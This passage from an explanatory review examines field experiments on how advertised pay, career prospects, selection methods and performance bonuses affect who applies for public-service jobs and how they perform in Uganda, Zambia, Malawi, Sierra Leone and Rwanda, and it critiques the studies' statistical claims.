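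The *recruitment experiment* took place in 315 other villages, each of which received one version of the leaflet. The 4,863 potential applicants were members of BRAC's new microfinance groups, which make small loans. They answered questions about themselves before they heard about the job, so unlike the Mexican applicants, they could not have been exaggerating to get it. Each woman then saw the leaflet and told BRAC in private whether she wanted to apply.

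Deserranno (2019) found in *Financial Incentives as Signals* that higher expected pay attracted 36 per cent more applicants, raising the average from 2.2 per vacancy with the low-pay leaflet to 3.0 with the high-pay one. But women who had volunteered in health care were 36 per cent less likely to apply when they saw the high-pay leaflet, while those who had not were three times as likely.

In the model Dal Bó and colleagues use, a higher wage adds applicants without removing any. In Uganda, higher advertised pay also discouraged some women who would otherwise have applied. Had it only added applicants, the average applicant might still have been less prosocial, but BRAC could have chosen from everyone who would have applied at lower pay. Deserranno could detect the lost applicants because she had data on women who didn't apply as well as those who did. The Mexican data cover only applicants,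 so they can't show whether the higher salary deterred anyone because of their motivation.

### Pay as a signal of what the job is

People may take the pay for an unfamiliar job as a clue to what the work involves, much as they may take a high price for an unfamiliar product as a sign of quality. They might infer from high pay that the work is hard or unpleasant or, as in Uganda, that it is mostly about selling.

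The Mexican model leaves this out, since the satisfaction a person gets from a public job does not depend on the wage. In Deserranno's model it can. A woman applies if

σY + γsλ ≥ u.

Here Y is her expected earnings, σ is how much she values them, and λ is the share of her time she expects to spend on health work. The benefit of this work to the community per unit of time is s, her prosociality is γ, and her outside option is u. If a higher Y leads her to expect a lower λ, better pay raises the first term and lowers the second.

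In an invented example, s is 10 and the outside option is worth 9. The low-pay leaflet leads people to expect to earn 4 and spend 0.8 of their time on health work. The high-pay leaflet raises expected earnings to 6 but lowers the expected share of health work to 0.5. Grace cares a lot about health work (σ = 0.5, γ = 1), and Ruth cares more about money (σ = 1.5, γ = 0.2). The table shows what the job is worth to each of them.

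| | Low-pay leaflet | High-pay leaflet | High-pay leaflet if beliefs about the work did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 10.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Ruth | 7.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |

Grace applies only if she sees the low-pay leaflet, and Ruth only if she sees the high-pay one. If the leaflets changed only their expectations of pay, both would apply at the higher pay. Grace doesn't, because she thinks higher pay means the job will do less good. She is mistaken, since the job is the same whichever leaflet she sees.

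The medium-pay leaflet partly supports this account. It raised expected pay without changing beliefs about the work, and it attracted more women who had never volunteered without clearly discouraging those who had. But Deserranno measured beliefs and applications in different villages, so the link between them is an inference. A shift of 6.9 percentage points in beliefs also seems small to explain a 36 per cent fall in applications from past volunteers.

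Deserranno found little sign of another possible explanation, that women did not want to look greedy. Women who cared most about earning respect were equally likely to apply whichever leaflet they saw, and they made their decisions in private.

### The women BRAC hired

BRAC appointed 301 promoters, usually choosing one from the two or three applicants in each group. During training, it paid them 3,500 shillings for attending and invited them to privately donate some of the money to a charity that distributes free bednets. Those recruited with the high-pay leaflet gave 55 per cent less than those recruited with the low-pay one.

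Over two years, 27 per cent of the promoters dropped out. The dropout rate was 14 percentage points higher among those recruited with the high-pay leaflet than with the low-pay one. When Deserranno controlled for how prosocial the recruits were, the effects of the leaflets shrank by about 40 per cent and were no longer statistically significant. She concludes that selection explains much of the difference. That seems right, but more than half of the estimated effect remained, so disappointment over pay may well have mattered too.

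More prosocial promoters were also 13 percentage points more likely to stay and performed 17 per cent better, according to Deserranno's published results. Promoters recruited with the high-pay leaflet visited fewer households and carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, but made about as much profit from sales. These figures count a promoter who had left as doing no work. Among those still active in May 2013, most of the differences were not statistically significant, so departures probably account for much of the gap.

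Promoters who stayed still differed in one respect, their choice of households to visit. BRAC asked them to give priority to households with pregnant women or young children, which take more time to find and visit. These households were 11 percentage points more likely than others to have had a visit in villages that received the low-pay leaflet, but no more likely in villages that received the high-pay leaflet. BRAC set monthly targets for the number of visits, but choosing the right households depended more on the promoter's own concern for the work.

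The low-pay leaflet, however, left more villages without a promoter. When Deserranno counted those villages as receiving no services, the high-pay villages still seemed to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. It is therefore uncertain whether the high-pay leaflet harmed the villages overall. Deserranno also registered the experiment publicly, as *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2016), more than two years after the trial ended, so the registration isn't evidence of which comparisons she had planned in advance.

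In response, BRAC changed its recruitment to emphasize the voluntary side of the role more and the earnings less, according to J-PAL.

### Why the results differ

Deserranno's explanation is that the Mexican applicants already knew what kind of employer they were applying to. The programme was new, but everyone had heard of the federal government. BRAC had never worked in the Ugandan villages, and women there had little besides a leaflet to judge by when deciding whether it was mainly a charity or a business.

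The commercial side of the Ugandan job probably mattered as well. Mexican agents had no goods to sell, so applicants had no reason to expect that a higher salary meant less public service. Ugandan health promoters earned money only by selling, so applicants could reasonably suppose that a promoter who earned a lot spent much of her time on sales. If BRAC had paid a fixed wage for the health work, advertising a higher figure might not have deterred the volunteers.

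The size of the pay gap is a less convincing explanation. The pay figures on the Ugandan leaflets look much further apart than the Mexican salaries, but in the information experiment the high-pay leaflet raised expected hourly earnings by only 30 per cent, close to the 33 per cent difference in Mexico. Size still seems to matter within Uganda, because the medium-pay leaflet raised expected earnings by less and did not change beliefs about the work.

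The two experiments may disagree partly because they used different measures. The Mexican finding relies mainly on a questionnaire about attitudes, while the Ugandan one relies on past volunteering, stated priorities and a real donation. The results are closer for reported past behaviour alone, since the higher salary in Mexico attracted fewer people who had done charity work, though it made no clear difference to volunteering. Past behaviour is an imperfect measure too, because a woman who has volunteered in health care has experience as well as goodwill, and people with more money may have more time to volunteer.

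The pools also differed in how much ability there was to attract. All the potential applicants in Uganda were literate members of microfinance groups, and those who applied had similar education and earnings whichever leaflet they saw. BRAC therefore drew somewhat less motivated applicants who were no more able. In Zambia, by contrast, Ashraf and colleagues found that better career prospects attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, but the talented ones whom the government hired were no less prosocial.

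Deserranno estimates an elasticity of 1.16 for the change from the low-pay to the high-pay leaflet. She regards the gap between this and the Mexican figure of 2.15 as consistent with the higher pay putting off some Ugandan women. But her figure covers only applications, while the Mexican one also includes acceptances. The Mexican elasticity for applications alone is 0.80, so the comparison doesn't support her explanation.

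No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The familiarity of the employer and the sales work are the most plausible explanations, because they would explain why Ugandan women drew conclusions about the job from the pay and Mexican applicants did not. An employer with an unfamiliar job to fill could guard against the problem by describing in detail how staff spend their time. Deserranno's model implies that this would help, because people who know what the work involves don't need to guess it from the pay.

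### Paying people to apply

An employer can also attract more applicants without changing the pay for the job, by paying people to apply. Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina tested this in *The Selection of Talent* (2021) with an employer hiring clerical staff in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The vacancies drew telephone calls from 4,689 people. Some heard that the job paid 1,600 birr a month. Others heard the same wage and an offer of 100 birr, about $4.50, for completing the application tests. A third group heard that the job paid 3,200 birr a month.

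According to J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*, 41 per cent of the first group applied. The payment raised this by 11.5 percentage points, and doubling the wage raised it by 18.7. Both offers raised applicants' average cognitive test score by similar amounts. The higher wage also raised the median score for non-cognitive skills, but the payment did not affect the average.

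Abebe and colleagues estimate that applying is expensive for many job seekers and that the most able tend to face the highest costs. They attribute this to who remains in the market over time. Able people who can afford to apply widely presumably find work and stop looking, so the able people still searching are often those who can't. This may be why a few dollars attracted better applicants, even though the money might be expected to appeal most to people with poor prospects. The improvement in applicants came mainly from women, the unemployed and people with little work experience.

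These results qualify the usual argument for demanding applications, that only serious candidates will take the trouble. A long journey to a test centre may instead filter out people who are short of money. The Mexican model also included a cost of applying, but it was the same for everyone, so reducing it could not have this effect.

J-PAL describes the payment as much cheaper than the higher wage, which costs 16 times as much for one month. That ratio compares the extra monthly wage for one employee, 1,600 birr, with one payment of 100 birr, but the employer has to pay everyone who completes the tests. With 50 applicants for a post, the payments would total 5,000 birr, or about three months of the extra wage. The payment is still far cheaper for a job that lasts several years, but it may not be for a short contract.

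Employers may be missing this opportunity. In a second experiment, local managers assessed applicants from the different groups, and 66 per cent of the managers underestimated the cognitive scores of applicants who had received the payment.

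## Field experiments on career prospects in Zambia, Malawi and Sierra Leone

A job can attract people by its prospects as well as its current pay. Junior civil servants often accept a modest wage for the chance of promotion, and some interns work for nothing. As with high pay, the worry is that the offer will attract people who care about getting ahead and not about the work. Researchers in Zambia and Malawi tested this by advertising a career to some candidates and a different benefit to others. In Sierra Leone, a third team kept the offer the same and varied who chose the worker.

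### Two posters for one job in Zambia

In 2010, Zambia's health ministry set out to hire two community health assistants for each of 167 rural communities, where the average health post had 1.5 staff. The assistants would spend four days a week visiting households to give advice and refer people to clinics. Their starting wage turned out to be $290 a month, compared with $530 for an entry-level nurse. In principle an assistant could rise to nurse or even doctor, because civil servants can apply to train for higher posts while drawing a salary. The job was new, so applicants knew little about it beyond what they read on the recruitment poster.

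Ashraf and colleagues developed a model which predicts that the most able applicants for such a job will also be the most prosocial. They designed two versions of the poster. One, used in 24 districts chosen at random from 48, listed the higher posts an assistant might reach and promised contact with medical experts. The other, used in the remaining 24, invited people to protect the health of their family and neighbours and become respected local leaders. Neither version mentioned pay.

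Both posters advertised a benefit, so the experiment can't show whether the career poster drew ambitious people in or the community poster put them off. Ashraf and colleagues chose this design because comparing the career poster with one that listed no benefits would have mixed the effect of advertising a career with the effect of advertising any benefit.

Once hired, all the recruits heard the same facts about promotion and trained together for a year. Any later difference in their work should therefore be a selection effect, provided they had come to see the job in the same way. To check this, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that named benefits of the job. Putting more beans on one card left fewer for the others, whereas on an ordinary questionnaire people can rate everything as very important. The table shows the average share of beans on three of the seven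 cards.

| Benefit of the job | Career poster, on arrival in 2011 | Community poster, on arrival in 2011 | Career poster, 2013 | Community poster, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future career | 16.4% | 11.9% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| Serving the community | 39.7% | 43.6% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Respect and status in the community | 3.7% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

On arrival, the two groups differed as the posters would suggest. By 2013 the differences had almost disappeared, mainly because those recruited with the community poster now gave more weight to a career. The groups never differed clearly in how well they expected the job to pay.

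### Were the career-minded applicants less prosocial?

The posters drew 2,457 applications. The researchers surveyed the 1,585 eligible applicants who came for an interview. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the posters had no effect.

| Applicants' characteristics | Career poster | Community poster | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score in final school exams | 24.8 | 23.3 | 0.02 |
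| Science exams passed | 1.44 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| Hoped for a higher health post in 5–10 years | 25% | 19% | 0.03 |
| Prosociality score | 2.34 | 2.51 | 0.24 |
| Applicants per health post | 8.7 | 10.0 | 0.61 |

The career poster clearly attracted better-qualified and more ambitious people. Ashraf and colleagues state in their abstract that career opportunities attract "less prosocial applicants", but this difference is not statistically significant. If the choice of poster had no effect on prosociality, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in four. Two other methods of calculating the p-value give 0.30 and 0.42.

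Three of the four researchers had earlier described the same experiment differently. *Do-gooders and go-getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2014) reported that the career poster attracted more qualified applicants "without displacing pro-social preferences", which were high in both groups. The 2020 account adds the theory that prosociality should fall only among weaker applicants. Average prosociality follows that pattern, with no gap between the two groups among the three best-qualified applicants for each post and a gap among less-qualified ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. The data are compatible with both this theory and the simpler 2014 view that the career poster did not affect prosociality.

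Another problem is that the prosociality score combines two answers. Applicants said whether they saw themselves in the community in five to ten years, and picked one of four pictures in which circles labelled "self" and "community" overlapped to different degrees. The researchers combined the answers to identify people who would stay because they cared about the community. But an applicant who hopes to leave for nursing school scores lower on the first question however much they care about patients. Some of the gap in prosociality may therefore reflect the same difference in ambition that was already measured.

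### Whom the panels chose

In each community, a panel of one district health official, one person from the nearest health centre and three members of the local health committee filled the posts. An applicant with no career ambitions who stood out in neither exam results nor prosociality had about a 9 per cent chance of being selected. Being among the three best-qualified applicants raised the chance by 15 to 19 percentage points. Ambition for a higher post raised it by 6 to 11 points, and being among the three most prosocial applicants raised it by 3 to 7. Family ties to village leaders or clinic staff made no clear difference, and panels seemed to apply the same standards whichever poster their district had received.

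To see what the panels contributed, Ashraf and colleagues simulated a lottery a thousand times, drawing two applicants at random for each health post. The lottery's typical recruits scored 2.46 for prosociality in districts with the career poster and 2.54 in the others. The recruits the panels actually chose averaged 2.55 in both. These recruits also had better exam results than the lottery's, but their results still differed by poster, at 27.2 in districts with the career poster and 25.6 in the others. The career poster therefore yielded recruits who were abler, more ambitious and, on this measure, just as prosocial.

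The researchers conclude that careful selection prevented the harm that a lottery would have caused. There may have been little harm to prevent, since even the lottery produced a gap of only 0.08, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

### What the recruits did

The new assistants sent the ministry a text message after every household visit. Over 18 months, those recruited with the community poster made an average of 319 visits each, and those recruited with the career poster made 94 more, or 29 per cent. Clinic records and a household survey matched the messages about equally well in both groups, so they don't support the explanation that workers who want promotion simply report more of their visits.

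The career group also organised about 37 community meetings per health post, compared with 20 in the other group. That is about 84 per cent more, although Ashraf and colleagues call it twice as many. The two groups worked similar hours, and the career group's visits were no shorter and no less likely to involve women and children. Just over a third of the career group's extra visits went to additional households. The rest were return visits, which the ministry wanted under its guideline of one visit to each household every quarter.

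Births at health centres also rose by 30 per cent, and children's check-ups by 24 per cent, in the career group's districts compared with the others. The researchers then surveyed 738 households with young children. In areas served by the community group, 21 per cent of the children were underweight. The share was 5.3 percentage points, or 25 per cent, lower in areas served by the career group. This is the study's best-known result, but it is less certain than the difference in visits, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.11 depending on the method. Children in the career group's areas coughed less, but there was no clear difference in fever or diarrhoea. Averaged over all the health practices and outcomes in the survey, the improvement is significant at the 1 per cent level, so the career group probably improved children's health, though it is uncertain by how much.

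The researchers could only partly identify which of the recruits' qualities mattered. The five traits that best predicted performance account for 44 per cent of the gap in visits, and the other 56 per cent comes from differences that the researchers did not measure. A ministry that had kept the community poster and demanded higher exam marks would probably have gained much less. The unmeasured differences could include motives as well as skills such as planning, which matters where families live far apart and the roads are bad.

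### Could a surprise explain the difference?

People recruited with the community poster learned only after joining that the job was the first step in a career. If they welcomed the news, they may have worked harder, and the experiment would understate the selection effect. If they disliked it, perhaps because they had thought of the work as a service to their neighbours, they may have done less, and some of the apparent selection effect would be due to disappointment.

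Ashraf and colleagues argue that disappointment should fade, whereas the career group's lead was steady, at 34, 30 and 30 extra visits in successive half-years. In relative terms, the lead grew from 20 to 51 per cent, because the community group's visits fell from 167 in the first half-year to 60 in the third. This is evidence against temporary disappointment but not against a lasting loss of enthusiasm, which the researchers accept could explain part of the result.

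Only 4 per cent of the community group dropped out during training, and later departures were equally common in both groups. This is weak evidence that recruits were not disappointed, because anyone who quit during the first year of service had to pay the government a month's wages for each month not worked. That penalty may partly explain the low dropout rate.

The surprise seems more likely to have shrunk the gap than to have created it. The community group put more weight on a career as they learned about it, which suggests that many saw it as a benefit, and few people would resent an optional promotion enough to make almost a quarter fewer visits.

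### The careers that did not arrive

The ministry required assistants to serve two years before applying for a higher post. The performance data stop at 18 months, so they cover only the period before any assistant could find out whether the promise of a career would be kept. J-PAL describes promotion after two years as the scheme "as originally envisioned".

The ministry adopted the career posters for its nationwide recruitment, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Motivating Community Health Workers with Career Incentives*. In 2018 the World Health Organization cited the study in a guideline recommending that countries offer community health workers a career ladder. Wintrup (2021), in *Promising careers?*, argues that the Zambian government gave people "false hope" by recruiting thousands of them with the posters but never building a career path into the job. He blames both the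 government and the experiment. In his view, the economists treated the recruits as civil servants and overlooked how reluctant governments had long been to offer community health workers careers.

Wintrup's evidence comes from six months of fieldwork in 2019 and 2020, including interviews with 15 officials and more than 30 assistants who were working, training or waiting for a post. In a later article, *Health by the people, again?* (2022), he adds that the programme was short of money and that other health staff were often unsure what the assistants were for. Zambia had trained more than 2,000 community health workers in an earlier programme by 1984, but officials he interviewed did not remember it.

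In a footnote, Ashraf and colleagues report that by 2019, seven years after starting work, 5 of the 307 original community health assistants had applied for higher professional training, and 3 of them had won a place and study leave. Hardly anyone was moving up, though this doesn't prove that they had no route to promotion, since entry requirements or family ties may have held people back. Some later recruits had no salary. *Strengthening the role of community health assistants in delivering primary health care* counts 3,191 assistants in 2020, of whom 1,049 were working as volunteers, and lists unclear career progression among the job's well-documented problems.

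Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2022) replied in *Commentary on "Promising careers?"*. They accept that Wintrup raises important questions about the uses of randomised trials but attribute his critique to misunderstandings. They point out, for example, that community health assistants and community health workers are separate roles in Zambia. This fairly answers the complaint that they studied the wrong kind of worker, because the assistants' post was a formal grade in the civil service. But the posters invited people to become community health workers, which blurred the distinction. The distinction also does not help an assistant who joined for a career and did not get one.

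Wintrup's critique doesn't undermine the main finding on selection, because the experiment measured whom the promise of a career attracts, whether or not the employer keeps that promise. But the critique does limit what a government can do with the finding. Ambitious recruits may lose motivation once they see that nobody gets promoted, as some of the Ugandan health promoters may have done when they earned less than they had hoped. Future applicants may also hear about the lack of promotions, and then the poster will stop attracting ambitious people.

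### Career prospects against wages in Malawi

The two-stage experiment in Malawi measured how incentives affected effort as well as who took the job. The charity offered one group of school-leavers an unpaid internship as census interviewers, with a recommendation letter and a chance of a permanent job, but did not say how large that chance was. It offered the other group 10,000 kwacha ($21.50) for up to 30 days' work, plus 500 kwacha for every eight households beyond the first 160. The wage was close to the median for people with their education, yet about as many people accepted the internship.

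After training, Kim and colleagues randomly chose about half of the career recruits to also receive the wage and bonus, and about half of the wage recruits to also receive the letter and the chance of a job. The other recruits kept their original terms. This produced four groups of 30 to 39 men, who interviewed about 21,500 households. The table compares the groups' accuracy and speed.

| Comparison | What it measures | Difference in error rate | Difference in interviews per day |
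|---|---|---|---|
| Career recruits with both incentives, against wage recruits with both | Selection effect of the career offer | −2.2 points | +1.39 |
| Wage recruits with both incentives, against wage recruits with the wage only | Effort effect of career prospects | +0.7 points (not significant) | −0.76 (not significant) |
| Career recruits with both incentives, against career recruits with career prospects only | Effort effect of the wage | −3.8 points | +1.05 (not significant) |
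| Career recruits with career prospects only, against wage recruits with the wage only | Total difference | −0.1 points (not significant) | −1.41 (not significant) |

The career offer attracted better interviewers. Given the same incentives, they made 29 per cent fewer errors than the wage recruits and completed 13 per cent more interviews. Offering career prospects to the wage recruits did not measurably improve their work, but paying the career recruits halved their errors.

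The last row compares unpaid interns with paid staff, as an ordinary employer would, and shows no clear difference. The interns were better workers but had less reason to be careful, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Results were best when interviewers were recruited with career prospects and then also paid a wage. The separate effects don't add up exactly to the total, partly because each comparison uses a different set of interviewers.

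Among the wage recruits, career prospects changed only their supervisors' ratings of their attitude to work, which were 51.5 per cent higher. Their interviews were no faster or more accurate. Kim and colleagues suspect that these men put their extra effort into getting on with their supervisors. Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee had modelled this risk in their 2014 working paper on Zambia, in which a recruit divides effort between serving the public and promoting their own career.

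The selection effect in Malawi is less certain than the effect of the wage, for several reasons. One reason is that the career recruits did worse in training than the wage recruits. They scored about 2 points lower on a 12-question quiz, on which the wage recruits averaged 8.4, and made more mistakes in a practice interview. Perhaps the career offer attracted men who were better at putting strangers at ease than at taking tests. The instructors also taught the career group a week before the wage group, so their teaching may have improved by the second week.

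All 11 trainees who failed came from the career group, so training screened out some career recruits but no wage recruits before work in the villages began. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 11 wage recruits who had the lowest training scores. The career recruits' advantage in accuracy shrank and their advantage in speed grew, but the conclusion did not change.

A more serious problem is that the two groups with both incentives had received them in a different order. The career recruits received the wage as a surprise, while the wage recruits had expected it from the start and received a letter as a surprise. Kim and colleagues think the interns may have seen the wage partly as a gift and responded by taking more care. If so, gratitude may also explain some of the career recruits' advantage in the first row. The researchers reply that gratitude should fade, whereas the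 gap stayed fairly constant, but the men worked for only 18 days on average, which may be too short for gratitude to wear off.

The experiment offers little evidence on whether a career attracts selfish people. Men who accepted the two offers had similar school results and gave similar answers to questions about their motives, attitudes to risk and patience. Neither these measures nor the training scores explained much of why the career recruits were better at the job. In the Zambian study, too, more than half of the performance gap remained unexplained. In both countries the advertised offer sorted people in ways that an employer could not easily have copied by screening.

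### Who chooses the worker in Sierra Leone

After the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, Sierra Leone's government wanted people in remote villages who could treat sick livestock and report signs of disease that might spread to humans. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues describe an experiment with these community animal health workers across some 360 villages in Kono district. A public meeting chose the worker in some villages, while in others state officials chose jointly with the paramount chief, the area's traditional ruler. The experiment therefore tested screening, and its results can't show how a better offer changes who applies.

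The workers trained for 21 days before the researchers randomly assigned incentives. Some workers received payments based on how they ranked against others. Others drew up a plan with their village, and ministry staff revealed how well they had performed at public meetings after six and 18 months. Because these incentives came after recruitment, they could affect only effort and, possibly, who stayed.

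The researchers scored each worker between 0 and 1 on the reports they sent in and how easy they were to find. Performance pay raised the score by 0.06 (roughly a third of a standard deviation), and community monitoring raised it by 0.05 (roughly a quarter). Letting the village choose the worker changed it by only 0.01. Voors (2023) reported in an earlier summary, *Recruiting and Incentivizing Service Providers*, that the selection method changed the pool of candidates but not the level of service.

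This is weak evidence that the choice of worker doesn't matter. The researchers asked both the village and the chief for a nominee, planning to pick between the two at random. In most places they named the same person or one of them named nobody, which left only 100 villages with two different nominees. For those villages, the margin of error runs from about −0.07 to +0.09, which includes an effect as large as that of performance pay.

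Voors and colleagues also built a model to explain why selection might fail to improve performance. Workers differ in their motivation, which is either zero or M, and in their ties to the community, η, which equals 1 for well-connected people and less for others. A worker's performance depends on both, because the same effort achieves more when people know and trust the worker. Villagers choose only well-connected people, while the state in effect draws at random from all the candidates. If ρ is the correlation between ties and motivation, and κ measures how readily workers respond to incentives, average performance without pay or monitoring is

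village's choice: κM(1 + ρ)/2

state's choice: κM[(1 + ρ) + η²(1 − ρ)]/4

The village does better if 1 + ρ is greater than η²(1 − ρ). For example, if poorly connected workers are half as effective for a given effort (η = 0.5), the village's choice is better unless ρ is below −0.6, meaning that well-connected people are usually the unmotivated ones. At exactly −0.6, the advantage of good connections and the loss of motivation cancel out, and an experiment would find no effect of selection even though the two methods picked very different people.

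We can't tell from the data whether this happened. When Voors and colleagues fitted the model to their results, their estimate of ρ barely changed from their initial assumption. The model also predicts that well-connected workers will respond more to performance pay, since their effort achieves more. Among workers chosen by the villages, the response to pay was slightly smaller, though the difference could be due to chance. *Local bureaucracy in Sierra Leone* (Voors, van der Windt and Jaiteh, 2025), the most recent listing of the project, still presents these joint effects of selection, monitoring and pay as a main question.

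The researchers suggest two more practical explanations. Every candidate had to live locally, speak the language and pass an ability test, so the village and the chief may have been choosing among people who would have done the job about equally well. Villagers may also feel too guilty to shame a worker they picked themselves, which would weaken monitoring where the village had chosen.

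## Field experiments on performance pay for teachers in Rwanda and Pakistan

Performance pay in Sierra Leone was introduced too late to affect who wanted the job. A government that adopts performance pay permanently will have to advertise it, and the bonus may then attract people to the job or put them off. Leaver and colleagues studied this with new primary school teachers in Rwanda in 2016 and 2017. In Pakistan, Christina Brown and Tahir Andrabi asked teachers which kind of pay they wanted and compared the teaching quality of those who made different choices.

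### The same money, paid in two ways

Rwanda requires upper-primary teachers, who teach grades four to six, to hold a qualification from a teacher training college in one of three groups of subjects. Each district hires separately for each group, so the six districts in the study contained 18 labour markets. These markets accounted for more than 60 per cent of the country's planned recruitment for 2016. Qualified people had a real choice about whether to apply. In a 2017 survey, only 37 per cent of recent graduates of the colleges were teaching, and those in other salaried jobs earned nearly 30 per cent more than the teachers.

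The experiment compared two bonuses on top of the ordinary salary. The fixed bonus paid every teacher 20,000 Rwandan francs a year. The performance bonus paid 100,000 francs, about $136 or 15 per cent of a year's salary, to the top 20 per cent of teachers in each district. A teacher with an average chance of winning could expect 20,000 francs from either bonus.

Half of a teacher's score depended on pupils' test results. The other half depended on whether the teacher was at school when an inspector arrived unannounced, had a lesson plan and taught well under observation. The scheme ranked each pupil's results against those of others in the district who had started at a similar level, so a teacher with weak pupils had as good a chance of winning as one with strong pupils.

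Seven markets, chosen at random, advertised only the fixed bonus, and another seven advertised only the performance bonus. The remaining four had a mixture because the researchers drew lots for each subject rather than each group of subjects. In Ngoma district, for example, a languages graduate could apply for an English post with the fixed bonus or a Kinyarwanda post with the performance bonus. The main comparison excludes these four markets.

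### Four groups of recruits

After the districts placed the new teachers, Leaver and colleagues held a second lottery among the 164 schools that received them. It assigned 85 schools to the performance bonus and 79 to the fixed one, regardless of which bonus their new teachers had applied for. This created four groups of teachers. The table shows how much each group's pupils learned in the second year, in standard deviations, compared with the pupils of teachers who applied for the fixed bonus and received it.

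| | Worked under the fixed bonus | Worked under the performance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited with the fixed bonus | 0 | +0.18 |
| Recruited with the performance bonus | +0.03 | +0.17 |

The selection effect (the difference between cells in a column) is close to zero under both contracts, while the effort effect (the difference between cells in a row) is large for both groups of recruits.

The study's headline figures come from a simpler calculation, which assumes that each effect does not depend on the other contract. It gives an effort effect of 0.16 and a selection effect of 0.04, or 0.20 in total.

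The effort effect was much smaller in the first year, at 0.06, and could have been due to chance. New teachers may need time to settle in before they can respond to a bonus. The bonus seems to have worked partly by getting teachers to school. Attendance on inspection days was 8 percentage points higher among recruits working for the bonus, from a base of nearly 90 per cent. These recruits also scored 0.10 points higher for their teaching on a scale from 0 to 3, though they may have taught better only while an observer was in the room. They were no more likely to have a lesson plan.

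### Protecting recruits from a loss

The second lottery could have upset recruits by giving them a different contract from the one they had applied for. To prevent this, the researchers promised every recruit a further 80,000 francs for staying until the end of the year, and nobody refused the new contract. A confident teacher who had hoped to win 100,000 francs but ended up in a school that paid everyone 20,000 would now receive 100,000 for certain. If a cautious teacher who had counted on 20,000 francs landed in a performance-pay school, they would get at least 80,000.

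People can resent a change even if it leaves them no worse off. Disappointment among recruits whose contract changed would lower the figures in the top right and bottom left cells of the table. This would make the effect of the performance bonus look smaller for teachers recruited with the fixed bonus (top row) and larger for those recruited with the performance bonus (bottom row). The measured effect was instead slightly larger in the top row (0.18) than in the bottom row (0.14).

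In a survey at the end of the study, recruits whose contract had changed reported fewer negative feelings than the others, which also suggests that they weren't disappointed. But this was one of four questions about morale and intentions, and the other three showed no similar difference, so the result may be a fluke.

### Did the bonus attract people who respond to bonuses?

The same comparison tests for *selection on responsiveness*, which happens when a contract attracts the people whose behaviour it will change the most. If this happens, an employer would gain more from advertising a bonus than a trial on existing staff suggests. Attracting higher-ability teachers can have a similar effect, because their extra effort achieves more.

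If the performance bonus had attracted such people in Rwanda, it would have raised results more in the bottom row of the table than in the top row. The difference between the rows is

(0.17 − 0.03) − (0.18 − 0) = −0.04.

Disappointment and selection on responsiveness would both make this number positive, so a negative estimate is some evidence against both. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.13, and at the upper end, teachers recruited with the performance bonus would have responded to it much more strongly than the others. If the change of contract was a pleasant surprise, as there is some hint in the survey, it could also have hidden some selection on responsiveness. The experiment found no sign that the bonus attracted more responsive teachers, but it did not rule this out.

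### Less generous recruits

Performance pay did not change the measured quality of applicants. The districts received 1,962 applications from qualified candidates, whose final college exam scores had almost the same distribution under the two advertisements.

Before the second lottery, the researchers also tested the teachers who took up posts. In a dictator game, each received 2,000 francs to keep or to spend on packets containing a notebook and pen for randomly chosen pupils at the school. Those recruited with the performance bonus gave about 10 percentage points less (p = 0.029), a large difference given that recruits in the schools later assigned to the fixed bonus gave away only 28 per cent on average. Teachers recruited with the two bonuses did not differ clearly in age, sex, personality or willingness to take risks, even though only the performance bonus was risky.

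This result gives some support to critics who expect performance pay to recruit people who are "in it for the money." But the gap in giving may not be entirely due to character. When the recruits played the game, they still expected the contract they had applied for, so those due a guaranteed 20,000 francs may have felt freer to give money away than those who would have to compete for a prize.

The districts' hiring choices are unlikely to have caused the difference. They hired without interviews, and a candidate with a given exam rank had about the same chance of being hired under either advertisement. In Zambia, by contrast, local panels favoured community-minded applicants, which may have offset the posters' effect.

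### What 18 markets can show

The lottery that matters for selection assigned whole markets, so although there were nearly 2,000 applications, the comparison is in effect between seven markets and seven others. If one district happens to have a good training college nearby, all its applicants may be better for that reason alone.

Leaver and colleagues therefore calculated their p-values by repeatedly reshuffling, on paper, which markets received which advertisements. They counted how often these hypothetical assignments, which could have had no effect, produced a gap as large as the real one. For generosity, this happened in about 3 of every 100 reshuffles.

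Leaver and colleagues also chose their statistical tests before they knew who had received which contract. An outside organisation gave them the data with the contracts hidden, and they tried different tests on simulated effects to see which detected them best. For exam scores, the chosen test was about as precise as the obvious comparison of averages would have been with more than three times as many applications. They registered the plan publicly in October 2018, before they saw the contracts. This is a stronger safeguard than in Uganda, where registration came after the trial.

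Even so, the precision varies a great deal from one result to another:

| Effect of advertising the performance bonus | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' college exam score (scale 0 to 1) | no clear change | −0.02 to +0.02 |
| Number of applicants | −4% | −26% to +34% |
| Recruits' score on a marking task (standard deviations) | −0.18 | −0.84 to +0.27 |
| Share given away in the dictator game (percentage points) | −10 | −16 to −2 |
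| Pupils' learning, both years (standard deviations) | +0.01 | −0.04 to +0.08 |
| Pupils' learning, second year (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.05 to +0.16 |

The exam result is precise, since 0.02 is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The researchers say they can rule out even small negative effects on measured skill among both applicants and new hires. That claim is too strong for the hires, because the interval for their marking task includes a very large fall in skill. The task gave recruits five minutes to decide which answers on a pupil's exam script were correct.

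The results for pupils' learning, which is what schools want from their teachers, are more reassuring. Any harm from selection over the two years was probably smaller than 0.04 standard deviations, well below the gain from effort. A benefit from selection is less certain. The researchers estimate that selection produced a fifth of the total gain in the second year, but the interval runs from a slight loss to a gain as large as the one from effort.

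### Why less generosity did no visible harm

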